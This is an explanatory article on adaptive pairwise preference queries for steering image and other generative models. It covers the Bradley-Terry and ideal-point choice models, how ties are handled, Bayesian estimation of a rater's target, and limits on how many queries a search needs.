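# Steering generative models with adaptive pairwise preference queries

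## The problem and the query loop

Adaptive pairwise preference querying is a family of methods for steering a generative model, a program that produces images, text or other behaviour. The program shows a person two of its outputs, records which one they prefer, and uses the answer to choose the next pair and to move its output toward what the person wants. The methods suit people who would recognise the right result but cannot fully describe it. Each comparison is called a query, the person who answers it (or an AI system in their place) is the rater, and the output the rater wants is the target.

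Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, give the example of Alice, who wants a picture of the street where she grew up. She writes a prompt and rewrites it over several rounds, looking at the image each time, until the result is reasonably close but more rewording doesn't bring it closer. If the generator puts a new image next to her best one, though, Alice can still tell which is nearer to the street she remembers. The question is how far a series of such choices can replace the description she is unable to write.

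### Why such a target is hard to specify

Part of the problem is that language is coarser than the space of images. Many streets fit "a narrow street of brick houses at dusk", and a generator that follows those words perfectly still has to settle on one. Rajagopalan and colleagues add that most people have a limited vocabulary for describing pictures, and that the models linking words to images make mistakes. Better models may well remove those mistakes, but a short sentence will still fit many streets.

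People also lack a shared scale for some qualities. *PrefGen* (Helbling, Rozell and colleagues, 2023) compares temperature with anger. Two people can agree on what 30 degrees means, but a slider set to 70 per cent anger has no agreed meaning, and adjectives offer only a few fixed steps between "annoyed" and "furious". People can, however, say fairly easily which of two faces looks angrier. Ratings have a similar problem to sliders, because a rater may be sure that an image falls short of the target but not know whether it deserves a 6 or a 7. This difficulty with scales is the main reason for asking for choices instead of scores.

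A specification also has to cover cases that its author never thought of. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a thesis on teaching robots, Bıyık (2022) calls it "extremely challenging" to write a reward function (a formula that scores a robot's behaviour) by hand. Demonstrating the task is often no easier, because people are bad at controlling robots with many joints. Comparisons in his driving simulations revealed that one participant preferred hitting another car to leaving the road, and that another accepted some collisions as near misses to keep up speed. Few people would think to write down either rule, or its opposite, before seeing two clips that raised the question. Comparisons do not always produce a clear answer, and in a ball-throwing task some participants were unsure how to judge throws that landed between the two baskets.

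"Hard to specify" can mean two different things. Alice already remembers her street before the first query. *GenIR* (2025), which studies searches for an image that only the searcher can picture, calls this known-item search and distinguishes it from exploratory search, where the searcher has never seen what they are looking for. Someone who wants a good poster may be closer to the exploratory case and form the preference partly by looking at posters. *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (2026) tests both situations: some participants could see a target image, while others judged candidates by their own taste, without a reference. A visible target lets an experimenter measure how far a candidate is from it. Without one, the experimenter must rely mostly on the rater's satisfaction, which doesn't show whether the rater found what they wanted or settled for less.

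### The loop

An image has far too many pixels to adjust individually, so the program adjusts a smaller set of quantities, which may be the wording of a prompt, attributes such as the age of a face, or transformations inside the generator. These quantities make up the search space. The program also assumes that every output has a utility for the rater, a number that measures how much the rater wants it. Nobody observes this number, so the rater's choices are the only evidence about it.

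For example, suppose the only thing left to settle in Alice's picture is the brightness of the sky, on a scale from 0 to 100, and she prefers whichever image is closer to the brightness she remembers. At the start, every value is equally probable. The program shows her images at 25 and 75, and she picks 75. If Alice never made mistakes, the target would have to be above 50, the midpoint between the two. If she instead answers correctly nine times in ten, the program assigns 90 per cent probability to the upper half and 10 per cent to the lower.

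This probability distribution over possible targets, given the answers so far, is the posterior. The next query should divide the range that is still probable, so the program shows images at 60 and 90, with a midpoint of 75. Alice picks 60. The program multiplies the earlier probability of each range by the chance of this answer if the target were there, then rescales the results to sum to one. The range from 50 to 75 now has a probability of 75 per cent, everything below 50 has about 17 per cent, and everything above 75 has about 8 per cent. The program then generates new images to divide the most probable range, and repeats the process. A wrong answer makes the estimate less accurate, but later answers can correct it because no region's probability ever drops to zero.

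The second query was useful only because of Alice's first answer. Had she picked the darker image at the start, the program could have predicted her choice between 60 and 90 fairly well and would have learned little by asking. A method that chooses each query based on earlier answers is adaptive. Helbling and colleagues describe their procedure as a kind of binary search in several dimensions, a description that also fits the toy case fairly well. Unlike the toy Alice, real raters have a reliability that depends on how far apart the two options are in utility, and the logistic choice model represents this. Some methods also show more than two outputs at once.

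The simplest way to end the loop is to let the rater decide when to stop. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) reproduces its instructions to online participants, who read the brief for a magazine picture, viewed a set of images and gave feedback, then repeated this with new images based on their feedback until they found one they were content with. They then selected a final image and scored their satisfaction with it from 0 to 100. Other studies set a limit in advance; Rajagopalan and colleagues allow 50 rounds. Bıyık also simulates a rule that weighs the information expected from another answer against the burden of asking for it.

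This loop is distinctive because the user answers by choosing between two options. The search in *GenIR* is similar and returns an image at every turn, but the user replies by writing a new text query, so someone who had trouble describing what they wanted still has to describe it.

### Two uses of the answers

A program can use the answers to search for one output without changing the model. Alice's choices then change the settings for her picture but don't affect the generator for other users. Alternatively, developers can use recorded choices to change the model's weights, the internal numbers learned in training, so that all later outputs shift. They often do this with a reward model, a network that learns from the choices to assign a utility to any output.

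Rajagopalan and colleagues search with a single rater, who views four images in each of 50 rounds, and they train no model. Two of the systems they compare against were trained on more than 55,000 and more than 58,000 image pairs. Those pairs show what many people tend to like but contain no information about Alice's street. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) also distinguishes offline training on a population's preferences from live adaptation to one user, where the choice of queries matters more because each one takes up the user's attention.

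The two uses also fail differently. In a search, the rater sees the final output and can reject it, so a poor estimate of utility wastes some time and perhaps produces one bad picture. After a change of weights, the model produces outputs that no rater ever compared, and nobody checks each one against what the raters had in mind. The estimate has to hold for those outputs too, so it must be more reliable to stand in for a specification in this second use.

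### Origins

Psychologists worked out how to measure preference from choices long before generative models existed. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone considered things like handwriting specimens and children's drawings, whose excellence can't be measured physically. He observed that the same person gives different answers when judging the same pair on different occasions, and he used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the two items are. Two drawings are close together on the scale if one beats the other 55 per cent of the time, and far apart if it wins 99 per cent of the time. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" and stressed that his law needs no physical measurement.

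Thurstone writes in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that the law of comparative judgement applies ideally when a single observer judges every possible pair several hundred times. Twenty drawings form 190 pairs, so even 200 judgements of each pair would come to 38,000. No one will make that many judgements to get a picture of a street, and adaptive querying is largely an attempt to reduce the number.

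Clyde Coombs, who had worked under Thurstone in Chicago, contributed the idea of a target. Tversky (1992), in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, dates the start of this work to 1948–49, and Coombs's article "Psychological scaling without a unit of measurement" appeared in 1950. People usually want an intermediate amount of an attribute such as temperature, but they differ over how much. Coombs placed people and options in the same space, gave each person an ideal point at the position they like best, and assumed that a person prefers whichever option is closer to that point. In a later experiment, he had people choose between shades of gray, and their choices made sense only if each person was assumed to have a concept of a perfect gray.

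Coombs distrusted the probabilistic part of Thurstone's approach because he thought it rested on strong assumptions that were difficult to verify. He preferred to use only the order of preferences. Later methods still model choices probabilistically. Helbling and colleagues, for example, take the distance to the ideal point from Coombs, but use it to determine only the probability of a choice, so the rater can still make mistakes, as in Thurstone's model.

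Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in *Biometrika* in 1952 (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Bradley Terry model*). The model gives each item a single strength and derives the odds of each two-way contest from those strengths. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley lists food technology, marketing research and sport among the main applications of paired comparisons. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews the many ways to derive the formula, and this variety may help explain why it appears in so many fields.

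All of this work concerned existing items. In the 2000s, machine learning researchers began to estimate a utility for every point in a continuous space, including points that nobody had compared. Rajagopalan and colleagues credit Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani (2005) with the basic method for learning such a function from pairwise choices. Such an estimate includes a measure of its uncertainty, which a program can use to decide what to ask next. Once generators could produce an image for any point in the space, the program no longer had to pick its options from a catalogue. Helbling and colleagues believed in 2023 that they were the first to control a generative model's attributes in this way.

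### What a positive answer would require

A rater's choices can serve as a specification only if they carry information about the target. A choice between two images yields at most one bit, and usually less. If the images are nearly identical, the answer is close to random, and if one is obviously worse, the program could have predicted the answer. Bıyık considers the small amount of information in each comparison an important limitation of the whole approach. Raters also have to judge the images by their resemblance to the target. A rater who picks the sharper photograph over the one that looks more like the street has reported a real preference but misled the search.

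The search space must contain the target, or something close enough to it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) identifies a related limit in APPO, a method in which the rater selects preferred images and an optimiser infers changes to the prompt. APPO assumes that the first prompt already contains the image's essential elements, and its developers acknowledge that a missing main object is hard to recover. If the prompt omits a dog that the rater wants, choices between images without dogs give little hint that one is missing. Asking the rater in words would reveal this at once, so choices between images may work best after the rater has described as much as possible in words. Experiments can easily hide this problem. In its test with visible targets, *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* used target images made so that the generator could produce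 them. This is a reasonable way to compare search methods, but it doesn't show how often a real person's target is outside the search space.

The number of queries has to stay within what a person will tolerate. In that same test, raters were satisfied after an average of 11.20 rounds with the new method and 13.93 with APPO, under a limit of 15. A baseline that rewrote prompts without feedback used all 15 rounds and did not converge, which is decent evidence that the raters' answers supplied information the rewriting lacked. However, the figures come from a favourable setting, and a round of feedback on several candidates may give the program more information than a single choice between two.

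Finally, the raters' errors must not mislead the program. Random slips of the kind Thurstone described tend to cancel out, though this takes extra queries. A criterion that changes along the way is a bigger problem. Rajagopalan and colleagues report that their raters moved between judging the overall content of an image and judging the position of particular details. They count this as a strength of human feedback, and it may be one, but a program that assumes a single fixed utility cannot represent such a change. Bıyık points out that when a rater's preference switches between two objectives, a model that allows only one treats the switching as noise.

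## How a choice is modelled

In the brightness example, Alice answered correctly nine times in ten for every pair of images. But someone who wants a sky brightness of 60 will almost never prefer 5 to 58, though they might well prefer 63 to 58. To update its posterior, a program therefore needs a rule that converts the difference in utility between two outputs into the probability of each answer. Most methods use the logistic choice model, which is called the Bradley-Terry model when there are two options.

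### From noisy utilities to a logistic curve

Suppose a rater compares outputs A and B, with utilities u(A) and u(B). *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) sets out the standard account, which adds a random disturbance to each output's utility, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution. The rater picks the output with the larger sum. The disturbance represents whatever varies between viewings, such as which part of the picture the rater noticed.

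The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve in which a draw falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Write Δ for u(A) − u(B). The rater picks A if B's disturbance is smaller than A's disturbance plus Δ. When A's disturbance equals x, this happens with probability exp(−e^(−(x+Δ))). Averaging over all values of x, with the substitution t = e^(−x), gives

P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−t) · exp(−t·e^(−Δ)) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

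where t runs from zero to infinity. The result is the logistic function of the difference in utility. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.95. The first unit of difference adds 23 percentage points and the third adds only 7, so a program learns little about the size of a preference once the answer is nearly certain.

The odds that A is chosen over B are e^Δ to 1, where Δ is A's utility minus B's, so each extra unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If an output with utility u has strength e^u, the probability that A is chosen is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, which is the form Bradley and Terry used.

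In a logistic model with one fixed level of noise, odds must multiply along a chain of comparisons. If a rater prefers A to B nine times in ten, and B to C nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1 at each step and 81 to 1 for A over C, a probability of almost 99 per cent. Dong and colleagues express the rule in logarithms: the log-odds must sum to zero around any closed loop of comparisons if a single utility underlies them. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, considers a person who prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.9, and A to C with probability 0.6. That person still ranks A above B above C, but the model cannot reproduce these probabilities, and real choices sometimes break the rule.

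So far the disturbances have had a fixed spread. To let raters differ in reliability, the general form multiplies the difference in utility by a noise constant k:

P(A over B) = logistic(k·Δ).

A larger noise constant k means less noise. At k = 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either output. As k increases towards infinity, the probability that the rater picks the better output approaches 1, however small the difference between the two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls k a rationality coefficient and notes that the usual Bradley-Terry model implicitly sets it to 1.

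### More than two options

The derivation extends to queries that show K outputs. Each output receives its own Gumbel disturbance, the rater picks the output with the largest sum of utility and disturbance, and the probability of choosing A is e^u(A) divided by the total of e^u over all K outputs. Computer scientists call this formula the softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, credit the economist Daniel McFadden with proving that choosing the largest noisy utility leads to this formula. A language model also uses a softmax to pick its next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that one can read this as a noisy choice, with the model's temperature as the scale of the noise.

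If three images have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the third image, the first two would have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The odds between those two are 2.7 to 1 in both cases, because under the softmax the odds between two options do not depend on the other options. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is close to an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) recounts that the Bradley-Terry model follows from this axiom.

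The property fails most clearly for near-copies. Suppose Alice likes images of her street at dusk and at noon equally, so she chooses each with a probability of one half. The program then adds a second dusk image that she can hardly tell from the first. The softmax gives each image a probability of one third, so it predicts that she will choose dusk two thirds of the time, but she would probably still choose noon about half the time. The error comes from assuming that the disturbances are independent, when anything that makes one dusk image appealing today also makes its copy appealing. Image generators easily produce near-copies, especially late in a search, when all the candidates are close to the estimated target. A query with only two options avoids this error.

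### Gaussian noise and the answer "about equal"

Gumbel noise is convenient, but nothing about human judgement favours it over other distributions. Thurstone's law used Gaussian noise. The difference between two Gaussian noise terms is also Gaussian, so the probability of a choice follows the cumulative normal curve. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses one scheme to derive the Bradley-Terry model from Gumbel noise and the Thurstone-Mosteller model, also called the probit model, from Gaussian noise.

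With a suitable choice of scale, the logistic and probit curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so they could hardly be distinguished with a realistic number of answers. On very easy queries, however, their error probabilities differ by a large factor. At a utility difference of 6, the probability of a wrong answer is about 1 in 400 under the logistic model and less than 1 in 4,000 under the matched probit model. If a rater clicks the wrong image on such a query, a program that assumes probit noise will therefore move its estimate much further than one that assumes logistic noise. Neither curve includes a fixed rate of careless clicks, which some methods add as a separate error probability.

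Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, tested how a wrong noise model affects a search. They simulated searches of 80 queries in a four-dimensional map of foods, generating the answers with Gaussian noise while the program assumed logistic noise. Its estimates of the target became less accurate, but the ranking of the methods for choosing queries stayed the same. The program was also wrong about how the reliability of answers varied from pair to pair, so the shape of the noise curve was not the only cause of the lower accuracy.

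A bigger change is to let the rater decline to choose. Under forced choice, a rater who sees no difference between two outputs must still pick one. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that ties are frequent when people compare chatbots. A model can count each tie as half a win for each side or give ties their own probability.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) adds an "About Equal" button and a smallest perceivable difference δ. The rater still compares the two noisy utilities, but chooses only if they differ by more than δ. The probability of choosing A becomes logistic(Δ − δ), the probability of choosing B becomes logistic(−Δ − δ), and "About Equal" has the remaining probability. With δ = 1 and two equally good outputs, the rater picks each 27 per cent of the time and presses the button 46 per cent of the time. In simulations,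 this option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. However, the simulated raters followed the model exactly, whereas a person may press the button out of boredom.

Rao and Kupper proposed this threshold rule in 1967, and *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces a version with Gaussian noise to Glenn and David in 1960. In 1970, Davidson proposed a different rule, in which the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two rules, setting both so that equal outputs tie half the time. At a utility difference of 2, the probability of a tie is then 0.25 under the Rao-Kupper rule and 0.39 under Davidson's. When ties are excluded, the odds of A over B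 at the same difference stay at the Bradley-Terry value of 7.4 to 1 under Davidson's rule but rise to more than 16 to 1 under the Rao-Kupper rule.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses how ignoring ties biases the estimated strength of preference. Suppose a rater follows the Rao-Kupper rule just described but cannot report a tie, so flips a coin whenever the difference is too small to notice. At a true difference of 2, this rater picks the better output 83 per cent of the time, and fitting a plain Bradley-Terry model to these choices gives a difference of only 1.6.

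### Two forms of utility

A noise model turns utilities into choices but doesn't determine the utilities themselves. There are too many possible images for a program to learn a separate utility for each one, so it assumes that utility depends on a few features in a known way.

In the linear form, utility is a weighted sum of features, u(x) = w·x, and the program has to learn the weights w. Bıyık and colleagues use this form for robots. If the weight on speed is positive, for example, faster is always better. This may be adequate for a robot reaching towards a plate among obstacles, over the range of movements it can make. It is often wrong for faces, because a rater who wants a man of about 40 will pick 40 over 20 but does not want a man of 90. A designer could add "distance from 40" as a feature, but would need to know the target already.

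The ideal-point form follows Coombs: the target is a position w, and utility falls with the squared distance from it. As *As you like it* (2018) puts the difference, too much of a feature can be just as undesirable as too little. Canal and colleagues write the probability that a rater with target w chooses p over q as

P(p over q) = logistic(k(|w − q|² − |w − p|²)).

*PAL* (2024) proposes ideal points for language models too, in place of the usual Bradley-Terry reward. Ideal points are compatible with Bradley-Terry, as the formula above shows.

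A linear utility model can fit a rater with an ideal point poorly, even when the rater answers consistently. Cao and colleagues simulated raters with linear utilities and raters with ideal points, each choosing between options with four attributes, and fitted several models to 100 choices at a time. As the linear raters went from random to nearly deterministic, an error score for a linear logit fell by 54 per cent. When the raters had ideal points, the linear logit's score did not improve at all, while two more flexible models improved by 5 and 7 per cent. This is close to the worst case for a linear model, because each simulated ideal lay in the middle of the range, so the preference for more below the ideal cancelled the preference for less above it. If the ideals had been near the edge of the range, a linear model would have been roughly right.

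Plain distance counts every feature equally, but Alice may care a lot about the angle of the street and hardly at all about the colour of the doors. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) therefore estimates the ideal point together with an unknown weighting of the distances. This is more realistic, but the program has to learn more from the same answers.

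### A choice as a soft cut

As an example of the ideal-point formula with one feature, let the target be w = 0.6 and the two outputs be p = 0.5 and q = 0.9. The squared distance from the target is 0.01 for p and 0.09 for q, a difference of 0.08. The rater chooses p with probability logistic(0.8) = 0.69 when k = 10, and logistic(4) = 0.98 when k = 50.

Now take the program's side, where p and q are known and w is not. Multiplying out the squares gives

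|w − q|² − |w − p|² = 2(p − q)·w − (|p|² − |q|²).

The |w|² terms cancel, leaving an expression that is linear in w. It equals zero wherever w is equally far from p and q. In three dimensions, these points form the plane halfway between the two outputs, at right angles to the line that joins them. With one feature, there is only one such point, in this case 0.7. A rater whose target is exactly there is equally likely to choose either output, and the probability of choosing p rises the further the target lies on p's side.

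As in the brightness example, a choice of p makes targets beyond the midpoint less probable without ruling them out. The program multiplies each candidate target's probability by the height of the logistic curve at that target, and the noise constant k sets how steep the curve is. At k = 50, the curve rises from 0.12 to 0.88 as the target falls from 0.75 to 0.65. For a rater with k = 10, the same rise is spread over targets from 0.95 to 0.45, so an answer barely changes the relative probabilities of targets in the middle of the range. An "about equal" answer is also useful because it favours targets in a band around the plane.

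With two or more features, a choice gives no information about the target's position along the plane. If two faces differ only in age, the answer does not help locate the target's hair colour, so the program also needs to compare faces that differ in other features.

Linear utility also produces a plane, but in the space of possible weights. The difference in utility between p and q is w·(p − q), which is zero on a plane through the origin. Cuts in the linear model can therefore narrow down the direction of w but not its length.

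### How reliability depends on the pair

The ideal-point difference can also be written as 2·|p − q|·s, where s is the distance from the target to the halfway plane, positive on p's side. In the worked case this is 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08. With a constant k, the choice probability therefore changes more sharply across the halfway plane when the two outputs are far apart than when they are close together, even if the plane is the same. It seems right that nearly identical images are hard to compare, but the formula also implies that very different images are the easiest to compare, which is much less obvious. Si gives the example of health insurance plans that differ in cost, provider networks and covered services, which are hard to compare even though one may really be better.

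Canal and colleagues let k vary from pair to pair and suggest three forms: a constant k₀; k₀/(2|p − q|), which they call normalised; and a decaying form, k₀·exp(−2|p − q|). The table gives the resulting steepness of the cut, 2k|p − q|, in multiples of k₀. Since k₀ is fitted separately for each form, only the changes down a column are meaningful.

| Distance between the options | Constant | Normalised | Decaying |
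|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Under the normalised form, the choice probability depends only on the target's distance from the plane, not on the distance between the options. Under the decaying form, raters are most reliable when the options are 0.5 apart in the units of the feature space, and unreliable when the outputs are near-copies or very different. Odds no longer multiply along a chain under the two varying forms, because the same difference in utility can produce different probabilities.

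Canal and colleagues offer these as examples, and their data cannot show which one describes preferences. They fitted k₀ to crowd judgements of 10,000 foods, in which people said which of two foods was more similar to a third. A rater who compares two images with her memory of a street she last saw as a child has no third picture to look at, so her reliability may follow a different pattern.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives another reason for k to vary: careful comparison takes attention, and raters spend more of it on some queries than on others. If k is zero for a query, the answer carries no information about the difference in utility. Answers may still split unevenly, because raters have a default leaning set by prior expectations and by whatever stands out. A 70 per cent majority for one option may therefore reflect that leaning rather than a difference in utility.

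### What choices cannot reveal

All of these formulas depend only on differences in utility, so adding 5 to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the standard result that choices determine utilities only up to such a shift. As a result, Alice's choices can't show whether an output is good enough. She picks the better of two images in the same way whether both are nearly right or both are hopeless, so the program has to find out another way, such as by asking her whether she wants to stop.

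In the ideal-point model, this cancellation also explains why choices between images without dogs reveal so little about whether the rater wants a dog. If the missing dog adds the same amount to every image's squared distance, that amount cancels in every comparison, and the rater's choices will fit the model perfectly.

Ranking outputs against each other also requires comparisons that link them. If raters have compared poems with poems and code with code but never poems with code, as in an example in *ResponseRank*, their answers give no basis for ranking a poem against a program, even though a reward model will still assign each a score.

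In the linear model, the scale of the weights is also lost. The choice probability depends on k·w·(p − q), so doubling the weights and halving the noise constant doesn't change any prediction. A rater with strong preferences who answers carelessly therefore looks the same as one with mild preferences who answers carefully. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separating the two takes a calibration reward, a case where the true utilities are already known. Without one, a program has to fix the scale by convention. Bıyık and colleagues gave their simulated raters weight vectors of length 1 and scored the estimates only by direction. That is enough to choose the best output for one rater, since the ranking of outputs does not depend on the length of w, but not to weigh one rater's preference against another's.

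Ideal point models avoid part of this problem. Because the positions of p and q are known, the pairs where a rater is equally likely to choose either item locate the target, and how sharply the choice probabilities change around those pairs determines k. If the weighting of the distances is also unknown, as in Xu and Davenport's version, its overall scale again can't be separated from k.

As in Thurstone's law, the size of a preference can be inferred only from the rater's inconsistency. A rater who never erred would reveal only the order of the outputs, and with a fixed set of outputs, many different utilities would fit that order equally well.

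## Estimating the target and the least number of queries

The logistic model gives the probability of each answer for a known target. In a search, the target is unknown, so the program has to use the model to estimate it from the answers.

### From answers to an estimate

Suppose only one feature is left to settle, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the target is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, with equal probability. The noise constant k is 10. The program shows outputs at 0.4 and 0.6, and the rater picks 0.4. A rater with target w gives this answer with probability logistic(2 − 4w), by the ideal-point formula. The program multiplies each target's prior probability of 0.2 by the probability of the answer under that target and rescales, as in the brightness example. It then shows outputs at 0.2 and 0.4, and the rater picks 0.4 again, which has probability logistic(4w − 1.2).

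| Target | Probability of first answer | Posterior after first answer | Probability of second answer | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probabilities of all the answers so far, in any order. Canal and colleagues state that this product assumes each answer is independent of the earlier ones once the target is fixed. A rater who repeats an earlier choice to be consistent violates this assumption, and the program then counts the same evidence twice.

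Maximum likelihood turns these numbers into a single estimate by choosing the target that makes the observed answers most probable. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) describes this as the standard way to fit a scoring function to Bradley-Terry data. It works well with many comparisons but can be badly wrong with few. After the first answer in the example, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.1, the lowest value available, although the rater has shown only a mild preference for the lower half. If the scale had no lower limit, the estimate would go to minus infinity.

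The alternative is the posterior mean, the average of the possible targets weighted by their probabilities. It is 0.36 after the first answer and 0.46 after the second. No other estimate has a smaller expected squared error. After the first answer, that error is 0.061 for the posterior mean and 0.131 for the maximum-likelihood estimate. Ignoring the answer and guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.080, which is still lower than that of maximum likelihood. Canal and colleagues use the posterior mean for this reason.

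Listing every candidate target is practical only when there are few features. With five values per feature, four features give 625 combinations and twelve give about 244 million. Canal and colleagues instead draw random samples from the posterior after each answer and average them to estimate the target. The samples come from a Markov chain, a random walk through the feature space that spends more time where the posterior is higher.

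### Why the posterior has a single peak

Under the logistic model with a uniform prior, the posterior cannot have two separate peaks. If it did, the posterior mean could fall in the improbable region between them and be a poor estimate, and a random walk could get stuck on the lower peak.

The posterior cannot have two separate peaks because its logarithm is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. This logarithm is a sum in which each answer contributes a term log(logistic(x)), where x is a linear function of the target's position. The slope of this term with respect to x is 1 − logistic(x), which falls as x rises, so the term is concave in x. Because x is linear in the position, the term is also concave in the position, and a sum of concave terms is concave. A uniform prior over a cube adds only a constant inside the cube. Between two separate peaks, the logarithm would have to fall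 and then rise, which a concave function cannot do. It can have a flat top, however, for example when no query has yet tested one of the features.

The two answers in the table are a small example of this. The first favours low targets and the second favours high ones. If the target can take any value, the product of their likelihoods has a single peak, at 0.4.

The argument still holds if the noise constant varies from pair to pair, but not if it depends on the target itself. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which the noise on each output grows with its squared distance from the target. A rater whose target is far from both outputs then answers almost at random. With the noise parameter set to 1, a rater picks 0.4 over 0.6 with probability 0.27 if the target is 0.6, but with probability 0.35 if the target is 0.9.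 Choosing 0.4 is therefore stronger evidence against a target of 0.6 than against one of 0.9, and the posterior rises again towards the upper end of the scale. This model may describe raters more realistically, but it does not guarantee that the posterior has a single peak.

### Cutting up the space without noise

If the rater never makes mistakes, each answer rules out every point on one side of the plane halfway between the two outputs, so the target must lie in the region that remains after all the answers. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, used this geometry to work out how many answers it takes to rank n items by their distance from an unknown ideal point when each item's position in a space of d features is already known.

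Knowing the items' positions rules out most rankings. Someone choosing between sky brightnesses of 20, 50 and 80 cannot put 50 last, so only four of the six possible orders can occur. With 100 items and two features, the 4,950 pairs give 4,950 dividing lines, which cut the plane into about 12 million cells. Every target in a cell produces the same ranking. Since each answer at best halves the number of remaining cells, the program needs at least 24 answers to identify the target's cell. Without the positions, it would have to distinguish every possible order of 100 items, which takes at least 525 answers. With n items and d features, the number of cells grows roughly as n to the power 2d, so the minimum number of answers grows as 2d·log₂ n.

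Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm comes close to this minimum. It takes the items in random order and finds each new item's place among those already ranked. Before asking about a pair, it checks whether the plane halfway between the two items cuts the region where the target can still be. If the plane misses that region, the earlier answers determine the result, and the algorithm doesn't ask. When k items have been ranked, there are k possible comparisons for the next one, but the probability that each one requires a question falls as 1/k². The next item therefore requires, on average, a number of questions proportional to 1/k, and the total over all n items is proportional to d·log n. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 features, the algorithm never asked more than twice the minimum number of questions.

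Pairs chosen at random do far worse. Every cell has at least d walls, and the program can determine the ranking with certainty only if it has asked about the pairs that form those walls. In two dimensions, a random half of the 4,950 pairs has at most a one in four chance of being enough to determine the ranking. The adaptive algorithm's result is an average over all possible rankings, but some arrangements of items require at least n − 1 questions even with two features.

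### Locating a point

Alice doesn't need to rank a catalogue. In *As you like it*, Andrew Massimino and Mark Davenport instead count the comparisons needed to estimate the target to within a distance ε, when the target could be anywhere in a ball of radius R.

With a single feature, a program that fixes its questions in advance has to ask about all 999 boundaries to find which of 1,000 equal intervals contains the target. A program that halves the remaining range each time needs 10 questions. Massimino and Davenport prove that a similar gap exists in d dimensions. No fixed set of comparisons can guarantee the required accuracy with fewer than about 0.74·d·R/ε of them, which is more than 2,900 for four features and a ratio R/ε of 1,000. Random pairs come within a logarithmic factor of this limit if the items are suitably spread. All the halfway planes pass close to the centre if the items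 are too tightly bunched, and many miss the ball if the items are too widely spread.

The adaptive method queries random pairs centred on the current estimate in each stage, then halves the search radius. Ten stages shrink the radius by a factor of about 1,000, and the total number of comparisons grows only as d·log d·log(R/ε). The constants in the proof are too loose to give a practical count, so the result mainly shows how the number grows. In simulations with three features, dividing a small number of comparisons among many stages made the estimate worse, because poor early estimates moved the search to the wrong place. With enough comparisons, the staged search was much more accurate than the fixed one.

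These results assume reliable answers. Canal and colleagues tested versions of both adaptive methods that tolerate some contradictory answers, using simulated raters with logistic noise and a four-dimensional map of foods. Choosing pairs completely at random, then combining the answers into a posterior and taking its mean, gave better estimates than either method. How a program weighs unreliable answers can therefore matter more than how it picks its questions. Canal and colleagues' own methods, which account for noise when choosing pairs, did better still.

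### A lower bound for every strategy

Canal and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every way of choosing queries and every way of estimating the target from the answers. They assume that the target is equally likely to be anywhere in a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions. After i two-way choices,

mean squared error ≥ d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe),

where the squared error is summed over all d coordinates and averaged over targets and answers.

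The proof uses entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. For a uniform distribution, entropy equals the base-2 logarithm of the volume, so it starts at 0 on the unit cube, which has a volume of 1. Each two-way answer lowers the expected entropy by at most one bit, so after i answers the expected entropy is at least −i. On average, the posterior is then at least as spread out as a uniform distribution over a volume of 2^(−i).

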